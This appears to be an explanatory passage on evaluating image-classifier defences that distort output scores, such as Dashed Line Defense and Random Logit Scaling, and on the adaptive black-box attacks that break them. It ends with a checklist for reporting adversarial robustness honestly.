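Dashed Line Defense uses a fixed rule to alter the reported margin without changing labels or accuracy. It divides the possible margins into intervals, and each interval into narrow bands. From one band to the next, the reported margin alternates between rising and falling as the true margin rises. With the paper's settings, a true margin of 5.85 is reported as 5.90, but a true margin of 5.90 is reported as 0.03. For a classifier with two classes, the first reported margin would give the top class a probability of 99.7% and the second 50.8%, although the true probabilities are almost equal.

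Its tests used only Square Attack, with up to 2,500 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, on 1,000 ImageNet images that each network had labelled correctly. The ordinary attack lowered a WideResNet-50's accuracy to 1.6% without the defence and 72.3% with it. The researchers then tried three versions designed to allow for misleading scores. The most successful, which sometimes accepted images with worse scores, lowered the defended network's accuracy to 60.9%.

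That version is a weak test because it left accuracy at 58.1% even without the defence. It was somewhat protected from misleading scores because it used scores much less. The 60.9% is therefore only the lowest accuracy among four attacks, and a better informed attack could lower it further.

An earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, turned the objective into a wave. Its inventors believed that the final version would resist attackers who knew about it, but *Dashed Line Defense* and *Random Logit Scaling* each describe a simple attack that takes the wave into account. The attack in *Dashed Line Defense* lowered a WideResNet-50's accuracy from 52.4% to 36.8%. The one in *Random Logit Scaling* raised the attack success rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 45.8% to 81.4%.

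### Is a higher query cost worth having?

The general objection to these defences is that they hide information without removing the adversarial inputs. This holds for the three defences that never change a label, because any image that fools the original classifier also fools the defended one. The altered scores won't stop attackers from finding such images with a surrogate model or a label-only attack.

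Defenders reply that making attacks harder is useful in itself. *Random Logit Scaling* argues that averaging many replies requires the attacker to send more queries and makes the attack easier to detect. A service that limits each account to a few hundred queries could benefit from such a defense even if a patient attacker would eventually succeed.

This reply is stronger for targeted attacks and small ℓ2 changes, where switching to a label-only method can still take thousands of queries. It is much weaker for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. Random logit scaling held Square Attack to a 48.5% success rate on a ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries, but RayS, which uses only labels, succeeded on 89.5% of images with 1,000 queries in a separate test with the same perturbation budget. These defences can make some score-based attacks harder, but an evaluator should report the result as a success rate for a stated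 attack and query budget, not as the model's robustness.

### Checks before reporting robustness

1. Allow more queries and plot the success rate as they increase. If the curve is still rising at the end, the budget was too small. A flat curve can mean either a robust model or a stuck search. With random logit scaling, Square Attack's success rate rose only from 44.5% to 46.2% between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The paper presents this as a sign of genuine robustness, but a search stuck on a lucky score would give the same result.

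2. Try larger steps or probes, and then a much larger perturbation budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey. A working attack should then fool at least 90% of the images if there are ten equally common classes. If it doesn't, the attack is at fault.

3. Repeat the attack with a second objective. If the first run used the true-class probability or the cross-entropy, switch to the margin.

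4. Run a method from the other family, gradient estimation or local search. If the defence alters the scores, add a label-only attack.

5. Compare the results with a white-box attack that uses several random starts. If the black-box attack does better, gradient masking is likely. When a defence changes only the scores, test the classifier without it as well. Since the labels are the same, the accuracy that remains there is also an upper limit for the defended model.

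A classifier that adds random noise to its inputs as a defence sometimes mislabels even an unaltered photograph, and an attack with 10,000 queries has many chances to benefit from such an error. The evaluator should also query each successful image several more times and report how often the classifier mislabels it.

An image should count as robust in the final accuracy only if every attack failed on it. The lowest accuracy under any single attack can overstate robustness, because different attacks may succeed on different images. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of the images but share only half of those successes, the remaining accuracy is 55%, not 70%.
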